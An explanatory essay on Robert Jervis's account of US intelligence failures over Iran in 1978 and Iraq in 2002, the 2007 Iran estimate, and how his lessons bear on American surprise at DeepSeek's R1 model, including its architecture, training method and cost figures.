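# Jervis's "Why Intelligence Fails" and the estimation of foreign AI capabilities

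## Iran, 1977–1979: why the CIA did not see that the Shah might fall

In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis explains two US intelligence failures that he had first studied for the government. In 1978 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) did not see that the Shah of Iran, a close American ally, might lose his throne. In 2002 American agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had active programs to build weapons of mass destruction.

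Both errors were in estimation. An intelligence estimate is a judgment by government analysts about something abroad that they cannot observe directly, such as whether a ruler will survive, what a weapons program has produced or, more recently, how capable another country's artificial intelligence is. The most formal American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate, which several agencies prepare together. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a recent classified assessment of Iran by the National Intelligence Council, a group of veteran analysts whose work is meant to express the collective view of 18 agencies. The Council expected that if Iran's leadership were attacked, the clergy and the military would keep power by following succession protocols, and it called a takeover by the divided opposition "unlikely".

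Jervis held a chair in international politics at Columbia University. He had made his name with *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), a study of how statesmen perceive one another. He argued that people fit new evidence to what they already believe, and that they are often right to, because most evidence is too ambiguous to interpret without some expectation. Robert Bowie, a former Harvard colleague, ran the CIA's analytic branch, then called the National Foreign Assessment Center. In 1977 he brought Jervis in as a consultant on Soviet intentions.

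Jervis came to study Iran by accident. In the autumn of 1978, Bowie told Congress that the unrest there was troubling but seemed to be diminishing. A few weeks later, serious rioting led the Shah to install a military government. Bowie asked Jervis to find out how the Center had got it so wrong, and paired him with John Devlin, a senior analyst close to retirement. Byrne (2019), in *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution*, names Jervis as the principal author of the resulting 186-page postmortem.

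### Three charges of failure

The protests had grown slowly. Secular critics circulated petitions in mid-1977. In January 1978 police fired on a crowd in the religious city of Qom, and more demonstrations followed every forty days. In August a cinema fire in Abadan killed some 400 people, and many Iranians blamed the regime. On 8 September the Shah imposed martial law in Tehran and eleven other cities, and troops killed about 300 protesters. Strikes then spread to the oil fields. By 11 February 1979 Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the religious opposition, was in power.

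Devlin and Jervis (1979), in *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis*, reviewed the Center's analysis only up to 7 November 1978, by which time it had concluded that the Shah might fall. They considered only the information that the Center's analysts had. They also distinguished three charges that people usually group together as "failure".

One criticism of the CIA's National Foreign Assessment Center is that it did not anticipate the Shah's fall. This is plainly true, though the American embassy in Tehran was just as wrong. Some academics and journalists thought the Shah was weak, but Jervis and his colleague found no published article that expected him to be gone by early 1979. Another criticism, also true, is that there were signs of serious trouble by the summer of 1978, which analysts neither recognized nor warned about.

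The charge that most directly concerns the analysts is that they made poorer use of their information than readers could fairly expect. Devlin and Jervis concluded that, given what the analysts believed at the outset and how little information they received, the Center was unlikely to have grasped the danger much before September, and its delay until early November was not surprising. But they also found "serious deficiencies" in how the Center worked, and thought that better methods would have made an earlier warning more likely.

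Jervis knew that this verdict lacked a firm basis for comparison, since it rested on one case. Agencies seldom held postmortems on successes or false alarms, so nobody could tell whether American intelligence was too complacent in general, or whether the faults in the Iran work also appeared in work that proved correct.

### A ruler everyone thought strong

In their account, most of the trouble predated the crisis. Analysts already believed that the Shah was strong and his opponents weak and divided, and they interpreted every report in light of that belief, though they made few gross errors in reading particular reports. In November 1977 the Center saw "no serious domestic threat" to his rule. A paper it issued in August 1978, as unrest mounted, carried a preface stating that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. Millions of Iranians hated the Shah, but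 the two men found the word "hate" in official documents only where one ayatollah was said to hate another.

The same belief shaped how analysts interpreted the Shah's behavior. From May 1978 the American ambassador and other visitors repeatedly found him listless, depressed or unsure of himself. Analysts who took him for a decisive autocrat saw these as passing moods. At one meeting a State Department official remarked that the Shah was a coward who had run away in 1953, when a coup backed by the United States restored him to power. This view was new to the intelligence officer responsible for the region. Once he accepted it, he stopped expecting the Shah to survive, although the evidence he had was hardly different.

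Experience seemed to support the optimists. Intelligence analysts had estimated in the late 1950s and early 1960s that the Shah probably could not last, and he had outlasted many of them. Later analysts who knew this record were slow to make the same prediction again. Their caution is hard to call foolish, because a forecaster who has raised several false alarms ought to demand more evidence before raising another. It misled them only because the danger was real this time.

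### Two beliefs that events could not refute

The CIA's analysts were confident in the regime partly because they expected two specific things. They thought the Shah would use force if matters became serious, and that the opposition, an alliance of clerics, liberals, students and merchants, would sooner or later split. Both expectations were reasonable, and most outside observers shared them, but almost no evidence could show them to be false until the regime was close to collapse.

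Analysts expected the Shah to use force if the unrest became serious. In December 1977 the embassy had no doubt that the authorities would restore order forcefully if student protests continued. It gave similar assurances in February and August 1978, as the protests grew far larger. Each time the Shah held back, his restraint did not prove that he would hold back next time, and analysts even found it reassuring. They reasoned that he would crack down in a serious crisis, so if he had not cracked down, the crisis could not be serious. Analysts who reason this way can discount a great deal of unrest.

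There were some grounds for doubting that the Shah would crack down. He had swung between repression and concession all year, he had committed himself publicly to liberalization, and Washington was urging him to use as little force as possible. The Center produced no paper on whether he would. Analysts changed their minds only in October, when strikes spread through the economy, because soldiers who could disperse a crowd could not make an oil field produce.

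Better analysis might still not have settled the matter. Writing three decades later, Jervis attributed the Shah's restraint partly to an indecisive character and partly to cancer. Because the Shah was dying and wanted to hand real power to his son, he had reason not to put the army in control of the country. He had concealed his illness from the Americans, including the CIA, and as far as Jervis could tell, his French doctors had not told their own government.

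The expectation that the opposition would split had the same defect, since its unity at any given time could not prove that it would stay united. The hope centered on Ayatollah Shariatmadari and other moderate clerics, who wanted reforms, while Khomeini wanted the Shah gone. In mid-August the embassy reported that the moderates did not feel able to oppose Khomeini openly. The Center left this assessment out of its finished intelligence, the written analysis it sent to policymakers. Later articles noted that the negotiations were going poorly, but did not explain how a deal was possible if the moderates could not risk making one.

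The two expectations also conflicted. Repression would tend to unite the opposition, and the longer the Shah waited for the opposition to divide, the more force he would need. Devlin and Jervis concluded that analysts should have held both beliefs with less confidence and told readers that any disproof would come too late to serve as a warning. They did not conclude that analysts should have dropped either belief, since a belief can be hard to refute and still be true.

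### Small changes, thin reporting and the daily deadline

The Center might have reacted sooner if the opposition had burst out all at once. Devlin and Jervis imagined an analyst who fell into a coma in the autumn of 1977 and woke the following summer. He would have been amazed, and would probably have questioned his basic assumptions. The actual analysts, who followed events as they happened, saw each riot as only slightly worse than the last, and frequent lulls made every peak look temporary. They compared demonstrations with those of recent weeks, when the useful comparison was with what a secure regime ought to face.

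Analysts missed the significance of concessions in the same way. In August the embassy suggested that a new prime minister and a campaign against corruption might satisfy the moderates. Within weeks a new government had conceded much more, and the moderates were still not satisfied. No one went back to the embassy's forecast to ask what its failure meant.

Analysts also knew very little about most Iranians. Because Iran seemed stable, Washington gave its domestic politics a low priority and collected little about anyone outside the elite. Analysts therefore had few reasons to doubt that the country was stable. Khomeini's sermons circulated in Iran on cassettes, but the Center received the text of just one. No American official had interviewed a rank-and-file demonstrator to ask what he wanted. Jervis adds that the CIA had two political and two economic analysts on the country. He sees the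 real difficulty as ignorance and rejects the common story that SAVAK, the Shah's secret police, misled the Agency. Almost none of the reporting he saw on internal politics came from SAVAK.

The analysts had to turn what information they received into news quickly. Most of the political analysts considered the *National Intelligence Daily*, a classified publication much like a newspaper, their most important outlet after the President's Daily Brief, and it took up a great deal of their time. One of its longer articles, in September 1978, covered the Shah's mood, the loyalty of the army and the state of the opposition in a dozen or so paragraphs of two or three sentences each. In the whole period, the Center produced no paper mainly about whether the regime could be overthrown.

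A National Intelligence Estimate on Iran was in preparation for much of 1978 and might have filled the gap. Devlin and Jervis compared successive drafts. According to the July draft, the Shah had the support of "all" significant elements of the power structure, though "sometimes" without great enthusiasm. By September, the drafters had changed "all" to "most" and "sometimes" to "often". Only someone who had read both versions would have noticed that the drafters were growing less sure. On 12 September, the State Department's intelligence bureau asked for a paper on the Shah's immediate prospects. It took more than two weeks to agree to write the paper and to draft it. Unrest subsided during that time, and according to the draft, the Shah no longer appeared to be in immediate danger.

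Bowie had told Jervis to concentrate on the analysts' work and probe less into the quality of the information they received, so the postmortem left largely open how much the reporting from Tehran was to blame. Byrne credits diplomats there with detailed work on the religious opposition, and suggests that much of it never reached senior officials, in part because it was sent by airgram, a low-priority form of dispatch. Jervis returned to the question four decades later in *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution as an intelligence failure*, a 2021 paper he wrote with Connelly, Hicks and colleagues. They analyzed State Department documents in bulk, including cables to and from the embassy and consulates in Iran. Their techniques included traffic analysis, which tracks the flow of messages, and sentiment analysis, which scores the tone of their wording. The study found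 that officials in Iran reported the protests but did not stress the severity of the situation until too late, while officials in Washington were distracted by other events. This qualifies Byrne's more favorable account, because even officials who read the cables would have learned about the protests more readily than about how serious they were.

### Being right and reasoning well

A few people took the unrest seriously from early on, among them the State Department's country director for Iran. Devlin and Jervis thought these people did so because they had seen the Shah as a weak and bad ruler since long before the protests, not because they were better analysts. The two men suspected that the pessimists had wrongly predicted his fall several times before.

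An annex reprints the general argument from Jervis's 1976 book that people who turn out to be right may have been no more open to evidence than those who turn out to be wrong. Robert Vansittart, a senior British diplomat of the 1930s, was credited with foresight for opposing the appeasement of Germany. But he made up his mind within months of Hitler taking office, and he fitted each ambiguous report to that conclusion just as Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain fitted it to the opposite one. People who turn out to be wrong look stubborn partly because they meet more evidence against their views than people whose first guess was right. An agency that promotes those who were right about one crisis may therefore be rewarding a disposition that happened to suit that crisis.

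Devlin and Jervis did not find the signs they would expect if analysts had shaded their judgments to suit the American policy of supporting the Shah. The State Department's intelligence bureau was more pessimistic than the CIA, although it sat closer to policy and so should have been more optimistic. Journalists, who had no stake in the Shah, should have seen the danger much earlier than officials, but they did not. Devlin and Jervis also did not find that analysts had reason to fear punishment for bad news. They could not rule out a subtler effect, however. Most analysts thought that the Shah was good for Iran, that backing him served the United States and that he was secure, and each of these opinions reinforced the others.

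Policy did keep analysts from seeing one contradiction. The CIA expected the Shah to use force if he had to, while American diplomats were pressing him not to. Analysts were not allowed to comment on American policy, and when Jervis asked them about the contradiction, they were startled and said they had not noticed it. He cut most of his documentation on the point from the postmortem because he feared a leak would help President Carter's critics. Some senior CIA reviewers thought policy had influenced the analysis more than he said.

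### The remedies

Devlin and Jervis wanted analysts to routinely set out rival explanations of events, with the evidence for and against each. The Center's papers usually asserted a single coherent explanation. A reader who already believed that the Shah was weak would have found almost nothing to change his mind, because the papers did not show why the analysts thought otherwise.

Explicit predictions were meant to test beliefs that events could not otherwise refute. The predictions did not have to be published or even accurate. An analyst would write down what should not happen if his view was correct, then check whether it happened. An analyst required in early 1978 to specify how much disorder the Shah would tolerate before cracking down would probably have named a level that the protests soon passed. One failed prediction would not have proved that the regime was doomed, but analysts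 would have had to re-examine a belief they otherwise never questioned.

The two men's remaining proposals were peer review on the academic model, the involvement of generalists with no stake in past forecasts, and regular contact with outside experts. Colleagues had deferred to the Center's senior political analyst on Iran, who knew the country and its language very well, and they had praised his long papers with almost no criticism. The case for outside experts is the weakest of the three. At a meeting with academics in late October 1978, several analysts were struck by the academics' pessimism, but other participants noticed no real difference between the two groups. Jervis later judged that more such contact would not have produced a much earlier warning, since most specialists shared the government's assumptions.

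There is some tension between these remedies and the argument about Vansittart. If the people who were right reasoned no better than the people who were wrong, better reasoning might not have helped. In the postmortem, Jervis answers that the dominant view is usually correct or close to it, so most of the effort spent on alternatives will bring no visible benefit and has to be justified by better analysis over many cases. Analysts would do such work only if their managers rewarded it.

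The CIA's leaders at first limited Jervis's postmortem to a handful of top officials, though instructors later used it in training courses. About six months after he submitted it, the head of the agency's political analysis office told him that her managers would soon hold a retreat to discuss it and would invite him, but he heard nothing more.

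## Iraq, 2002, and the 2010 book: why a plausible belief went untested

After American forces invaded Iraq in 2003 and found none of the weapons that had been the main argument for war, Jervis led a small group of academics who studied the failure and advised the CIA on remedies. In theory, the analysts had an easier task than their predecessors on Iran, because they had to judge what a government possessed, and most people expect capabilities to be easier to discern than intentions.

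After the Gulf War of 1991, the CIA discovered that it had badly underestimated Saddam Hussein's weapons programs. United Nations inspectors then spent years dismantling the programs while Iraqi officials hid documents and equipment. The inspectors left in 1998, and American agencies never found adequate sources to replace them. In 2002, with the Bush administration moving toward war, Congress insisted on a National Intelligence Estimate. The agencies wrote it hurriedly and delivered it in October.

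### What the agencies concluded, and what was there

In a 2011 essay for FPRI, an American foreign-policy institute, the political scientist Joshua Rovner summarized the estimate's main findings. The drafters concluded that Iraq was making chemical weapons and held 100 to 500 tons of agent, including mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin and VX. No earlier estimate had gone above 100 tons. The drafters also stated, for the first time without qualification, that Iraq had biological weapons, and they believed it could make more in mobile plants. They were more guarded about nuclear weapons, judging that Iraq did not yet have a bomb or enough material for one, but was intent on getting both and might succeed before 2010, or within months if it bought the material abroad.

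The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question. It thought Iraq might be rebuilding its program but found the evidence inadequate to conclude that it was.

Postwar investigators found no stockpiles or active programs. Saddam seems to have realized in the 1990s that he could not sustain the programs under sanctions and inspections. He meant to resume them once sanctions ended. Until then, he wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he still had the weapons.

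### The aluminum tubes

In the spring of 2001 the CIA began to study high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq was buying in secret. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for bombs need tubes of this general kind. The agency's lead analyst, who had worked in the enrichment industry, decided almost at once that the tubes were for centrifuges. His superiors passed this conclusion to policymakers, and put it in the President's Daily Brief, before other agencies could examine the material. Having told policymakers, the CIA could not easily back down.

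In Jervis's account, people often confused the claim that the tubes could be used in centrifuges with the much stronger claim that Iraq had bought them for that purpose. Iraq had actually bought them for artillery rockets. But the Army center that should have known the most about rockets judged the tubes a poor choice for rocket bodies because it had overlooked the Italian rocket that Iraq was copying. The CIA apparently declined to ask for that rocket's specifications because it considered the matter settled.

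Most agencies also took Iraq's use of intermediaries to buy the tubes as a sign that they were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy pointed out that UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing such tubes even for conventional weapons. Iraq would have hidden the purchase in either case, so the secrecy didn't indicate whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges.

Yet the Department of Energy agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program, and nobody asked how, if not with the tubes. Jervis suspects that the department's analysts believed reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA had sent a cable discrediting those reports, but a technical failure kept the analysts from receiving it. George Tenet, who headed both the CIA and the intelligence community, apparently did not know that the agencies disagreed about the tubes until they were drafting the estimate.

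### Curveball

The judgment about biological weapons relied heavily on one man, an Iraqi code-named Curveball, who told German intelligence that Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile laboratories. He had made it up. The Germans restricted American access to him, and the one American who met him came away skeptical. CIA analysts worked from American summaries of German summaries of what he said, without seeing transcripts.

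The CIA's operations directorate, which had the most experience in spotting fabricators, did not start to vet him until late 2002. Some of its officers apparently thought the analysts could do this better, by checking whether his story fit their other information. That is circular, since the analysts would think him reliable because his story fit, and would then trust the story more because they thought him reliable.

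Curveball's reports fit very well with what American specialists already believed, which was that countries were moving biological weapons work out of large fixed plants. Iraqi officials had also admitted considering production in trucks, though they said they had rejected the idea. Curveball may have looked up on the internet what outsiders thought they knew. When overhead photographs appeared to contradict one of his crucial claims, analysts attributed this to Iraqi deception. His reports even made chemical weapons analysts more confident.

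Jervis seriously considers the possibility that much of this was bad luck. Without Curveball, and with a different analyst assigned to the tubes, the estimate would have been much less alarming. But he thinks a sound system should cope with one lying source and one overconfident analyst.

### How much work plausibility did

Jervis's explanation, first published in a 2006 article, "Reports, Politics and Intelligence Failures", is that the analysts' conclusion rested mainly on its plausibility, meaning how well it fit what they already believed, rather than on specific evidence. Saddam had used chemical weapons against Iran. He had money, skilled technicians and a record of concealment. Above all, it made no sense to them that he would obstruct inspectors and risk an invasion if he had nothing to hide.

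Papers on the tubes and the mobile laboratories rarely mentioned this background, but it determined how analysts read the evidence. At the UN Security Council in February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell played intercepted orders telling Iraqi bases to remove all traces of banned weapons. Most listeners took this for a cover-up, but it now appears that the Iraqis were trying to show that the programs were gone. Jervis remarks that people would rightly have drawn a very different conclusion if the same messages had come from Canada.

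The dissenters reasoned in much the same way. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the story that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger because it thought Iraq would not risk a deal it was bound to be caught making. The bureau had not read the reports more carefully than anyone else. It reached the better answer because it started from a different belief, as did the few people who had expected trouble in Iran.

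Jervis accepts that analysts rely on plausibility, since most conclusions reached this way are correct, but he faults these analysts for not realizing how much they relied on it. They counted each ambiguous report as new support for their belief, when it looked supportive only because they already held that belief. Their confidence therefore rose as they received more information, even though that information was worth very little.

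At the White House, President Bush heard the evidence the CIA could make public and asked whether this was the best it had. Tenet called the case a "slam-dunk". In Jervis's reading, Bush was reacting to the particular items he had just heard, while Tenet was reacting to the case as a whole.

Jervis concludes that careful analysts in 2002 should still have judged that Iraq probably had active programs and perhaps a small stockpile, but with much less certainty. They should also have explained that this judgment came largely from Saddam's past behavior. Borrowing a comparison from the political scientist Richard Betts, Jervis says the evidence was good enough to find against Saddam in a civil suit but not to convict him in a criminal trial. Froscher (2010), in *Intelligence in Public Literature*, a review for the CIA's own journal, agrees that readers would have found any claim that Saddam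 had ended his programs highly implausible, even if there had been evidence for it. Israeli intelligence did assign a team to argue that he had destroyed his weapons, but the team persuaded nobody.

The testimony of Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who defected in 1995, fits this conclusion least well. He told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological stocks and that the programs were moribund. The public heard the opposite. Jervis cannot explain why analysts made so little of what Kamel had actually said. If they had given it weight, they would at least have considered the possibility that Iraq had disarmed, which they never did.

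### Whether political pressure produced the answer

The most popular explanation of the failure is politicization, the bending of intelligence judgments to suit policymakers. Jervis was at first inclined to believe it, but he changed his mind after making comparisons that most commentary had neglected.

If pressure from the White House produced the judgment, services under no such pressure should have judged differently. As far as Jervis can tell, all of them thought Iraq had active programs, including those of countries that opposed the war. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because intelligence services trade reports and their errors are therefore not independent. Curveball, for example, was a German source. The French president, Jacques Chirac, said that the services "intoxicate each other". Jervis also mentions signs that the Germans and Russians doubted the nuclear part.

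Jervis's comparisons within American intelligence are more convincing. The administration pressed hard for evidence that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, and the Defense Department set up a unit to find it, but the agencies still denied there was credible evidence of a collaborative relationship. They also warned, without being asked, that Iraq would be difficult to govern after an invasion. The alarming analysis of the tubes began before there was much pressure, and detailed reports of mobile laboratories began arriving in 2000, under President Clinton.

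Rovner has made the strongest case on the other side. In *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008), he argued that leaders who commit to a controversial policy have good reason to press intelligence agencies for public support, since the public assumes that the agencies know things nobody else does. The evidence from Iraq in his FPRI essay is largely about timing. Until mid-2002, American and British analysts suspected that Iraq had kept some weapons but were candid about how little they knew. Over the next few months, most of their doubts disappeared. The drafters of the estimate based its new upper limit of 500 tons of chemical agent on the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 war, not on new information. Three days after Congress received the estimate, the CIA published a version without qualifying phrases such as "we judge". Rovner thinks the pressure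 was mostly indirect, with officials repeating the same questions until analysts understood which answer they wanted.

Jervis anticipates much of this in his book. Analysts can disagree about whether they faced pressure or legitimate probing, and outsiders tend to decide which it was according to their views on the war. He attributes much of the change since the Clinton years to new, though mistaken, reports. He also points out that officials who exaggerate what the agencies told them evidently did not get the answer they wanted. Both he and Senate investigators looked for analysts who blamed their errors on pressure and found none. Richard Kerr, who led an internal review for the CIA, suggested to the investigators that such people might be "wiser than to come talk to you". But as Jervis notes, Kerr's published review, *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues,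 2005), does not stress pressure either.

Jervis and Rovner disagree less than this suggests. Jervis concedes that the political climate encouraged excessive certainty and made it hard to reopen the question. Rovner accepts that analysts already suspected Iraq before the pressure began. Pressure seems to explain a good deal of the estimate's tone and some of its numbers, but much less of the underlying belief.

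### The searches that found nothing

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. They found nothing at a suspected key biological weapons site and saw the aluminum tubes being made into rockets, but neither American nor British intelligence revised its estimates. Jervis's review of Britain's official inquiry into the war, *The mother of all post-mortems* (2017), lists the unchanged estimates among the puzzles he wished the inquiry had addressed, since Saddam was finally cooperating in the last month before the invasion.

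The belief went untested partly because analysts had a ready explanation for finding nothing. According to one CIA memo, "years of fruitless searches" by the earlier inspectors indicated that Iraq's biological weapons plants were "well hidden". Analysts treated Iraqi concealment as a fact when it was a hypothesis that no failed search could count against. The belief that the Shah would eventually use force was similarly insulated from evidence.

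Absence of evidence counts as evidence of absence when there is good reason to expect that a search would have found something. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, liked to say that it doesn't, and that is sometimes true. The West went for years without knowing that the Soviet Union had kept its biological weapons program after signing a treaty against such weapons. But if Iraq was building centrifuges, it should have been shopping for other centrifuge parts as well as tubes. Mobile laboratories full of anthrax should have had safety equipment. The CIA also made a major effort to question Iraqi scientists and learned little from them, which the estimate should have mentioned but didn't.

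Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a search that finds nothing should change a belief. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration and are neither Jervis's nor estimates of how good the real inspections were.

Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a program exists, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. A search can find nothing either because the program exists and the search missed it (0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45) or because there is no program (0.10). After one empty search, the probability that the program exists is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. After four independent empty searches, it is 36%.

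Now suppose the program is so well hidden that each search has only a 10% chance of finding it. One empty search then lowers the probability from 90% to 89%, and it would take about 26 empty searches to lower it to roughly 36%. If searches have no chance of finding the program, empty ones don't change the probability at all.

So an analyst in early 2003 could reasonably have stayed fairly confident, because there were some grounds for thinking the searches were poor. The inspectors had time to follow up only about half of the leads that Britain gave them, and the United States may not have shared everything it had. Searches based on the same bad tips are also not independent of one another. But the analyst still needed to ask how likely the inspectors were to find something, and as far as the record shows, nobody did.

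Jervis and Rovner largely agree about the last months before the war. Jervis thinks that by the end of 2002 intelligence officers realized the war was coming whatever they wrote, and stopped doing serious and unbiased work. He calls this a conjecture, and adds that people should learn from the Iraq case not to accept claims just because they are plausible. Rovner adds that the agencies had made their estimates public, so revising them would have meant admitting error during a political fight.

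### Learning from failures alone

The book examines only failures, a weakness Jervis had already admitted in his work on Iran. He notes that oxygen is present in every intelligence failure but does not cause any of them. The political scientist James Lebovic, who called the book important in a 2010 review, summarized Jervis's criticism that analysts do not state their assumptions, consider rival hypotheses or look for evidence that might prove them wrong. The same habits may well lie behind many correct estimates.

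Jervis's partial reply is that a single failure can contain useful comparisons. The agencies resisted pressure over Iraq's alleged ties to al-Qaeda but were wrong about its weapons, in the same months and under the same leaders. This contrast casts doubt on some explanations, but it does not show how much his preferred methods would improve the overall record, and he does not claim that it does.

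He is harder on the official inquiries, which he thinks mostly inferred bad methods from the wrong answer. He asks whether the Senate would have written the same scathing report about the same analysis if the weapons had turned up, and it obviously would not have. In his 2017 review he extends the point to Britain's inquiry, whose members insisted they had avoided hindsight, though there would have been no inquiry if the war had gone well.

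Jervis thinks a good deal of the certainty was avoidable. Gabriel Schoenfeld pushed Jervis's argument too far in *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, another review of the book, in the Wall Street Journal, when he took Jervis to be saying that the debacle was "almost preordained". Jervis also wonders whether his consulting work made him unduly sympathetic to the CIA.

### Iran again, 2007

The agencies soon had a chance to show what they had learned. In 2005 they had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In December 2007 the government published the key judgments of a new National Intelligence Estimate. The agencies now concluded, also with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. They had only moderate confidence that it had not restarted the program by mid-2007, and they thought Iran was at least keeping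 open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

In some ways this was what Jervis had wanted. The analysts had considered that a hostile government with a history of concealment might have changed course, a possibility nobody had raised about Iraq. They stated their confidence in each judgment separately and explained what their terms meant. Jervis also welcomed the new practice of footnoting estimates to link statements to the reports behind them.

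Critics thought the agencies had overcorrected. John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, accused the drafters of making policy under the guise of intelligence. A more substantive objection was that the drafters had used a footnote to exclude Iran's declared uranium enrichment from their definition of "nuclear weapons program", although producing fissile material is usually the hardest part of building a bomb. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate a few weeks later that in hindsight he would have presented the finding differently.

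The suspicion of overcorrection had some basis. Jervis argues that people trying not to repeat a bad mistake often make the opposite one, as the CIA did when it underestimated Iraq before 1991 and overestimated it in 2002. But the analysts seem to have been right on the main point. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, with only scattered work afterward. By Jervis's standard, being right does not settle whether the analysts reasoned any better than they had about Iraq.

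## Chinese AI models, 2023–2026: the surprise over DeepSeek and what followed

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few Americans had heard of, released R1, an AI model that roughly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time in mathematics and programming. A week later Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* noted that senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

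Jervis died in 2021, so applying his book to this episode is inference. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) comes closest to making the connection. It groups DeepSeek with Iraq's missing weapons as a surprise to people who had expected the opposite, but it cites Jervis only on the danger of assuming that rivals think as we do.

### What people expected in 2024

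In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner asked the pseudonymous essayist Gwern why some advanced chips were so cheap in Chinese wholesale markets. Gwern (2024) answered in *The State of Chinese AI* with an "extreme bear case". He wrote that China probably had hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H100 chips, but in lots too small and scattered to train a leading model. He argued that Chinese laboratories imitated Western products because imitation was safe, and that investors and founders had little reason to take risks. He concluded that China would always seem to be "just 6 months behind", even if American sanctions ended.

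Gwern did not hold this view very strongly, since he knew no Mandarin. He also gave his readers three dated questions, which is close to what Devlin and Jervis had wanted from analysts on Iran. He asked whose research everyone would be rushing to imitate in six months, where the best AI data center would be in twelve, and whether people would use a Chinese model for their hardest tasks in eighteen because it was undeniably better. He did badly on the first, because by May 2025 laboratories in many countries were imitating R1. He did well on the other two, since the best data centers were still American in November 2025 and the best Chinese models still trailed in May 2026.

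Other people who worried about AI risk had been less careful. One had written that China had neither the resources nor any interest in competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. When a critic collected statements like this in 2025, some defenders replied that China was only following quickly, and that everyone had expected this. When the critic asked what would show that China was racing, one defender suggested a dramatic step, such as the government concentrating much of the country's computing power in a state project. That is a fair test, but anyone who waited for it would get very little warning.

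Estimates in Washington of China's lag varied a good deal. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told senior officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, a summary of findings from April 2025, a House committee that investigated DeepSeek thought the American lead was probably about three months, not the "often-cited" 18. OpenAI had a commercial interest in appearing to lead, and neither figure is very informative unless we know which abilities were compared.

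There were public signs that DeepSeek was a serious company. The Cipher Brief lists admiring profiles in the Chinese press from 2023, which described its pursuit of AGI and its 1,950-square-meter office in Beijing's technology district. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, had written about DeepSeek several times, and some Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot in the fall of 2024. The article acknowledges that these signs are easier to see in hindsight, and many Chinese startups could have had glowing profiles and a large office. Two models that anyone could have tested were much better evidence. DeepSeek's V2, released in May 2024, was cheap enough to start a price war in China, and in November the company offered a preview of R1, ten weeks after OpenAI first showed a reasoning model.

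### What DeepSeek built

DeepSeek released V3, the model underneath R1, in December 2024. Its technical report describes a "mixture of experts" network that has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text, which saves a great deal of arithmetic. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to handle than the usual 16-bit ones, and compressed the data that the model keeps in memory while it generates text.

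Some of this ingenuity was a response to export controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for China to comply with the 2022 American rules. The H800 calculated about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek's engineers wrote low-level code so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them.

R1 added reasoning, meaning that the model works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek's paper on R1 explains the training. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program checks each against the known solution and assigns a reward. The training then scores each answer relative to its group:

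advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Over many thousands of questions, training makes answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely.

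A trial version, R1-Zero, learned to reason this way without human examples of reasoning. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. For R1, DeepSeek added a small set of readable worked examples and more rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025.

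### The $5.6 million figure

According to its technical report, DeepSeek used 2.664 million H800 chip-hours to train V3 on its main body of text, 119,000 to extend the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for the final stage. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The later Nature paper reports that turning V3 into R1 cost an additional $294,000.

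The chip-hours are believable. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, well within what an H800 can do.

The $5.6 million figure is the estimated cost of renting the chips for one successful training run. DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, the 2,048 H800s in the cluster would have cost about $61 million. Many commentators nonetheless compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend in total.

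V3's training cost should be compared with the training costs of other models. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from July 2024 that V3 beat on most tests. That was about eleven times as many chip-hours as V3 took. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that one of its leading models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek was more efficient than its best competitors, but by several-fold at most, far below the ratio in the headlines.

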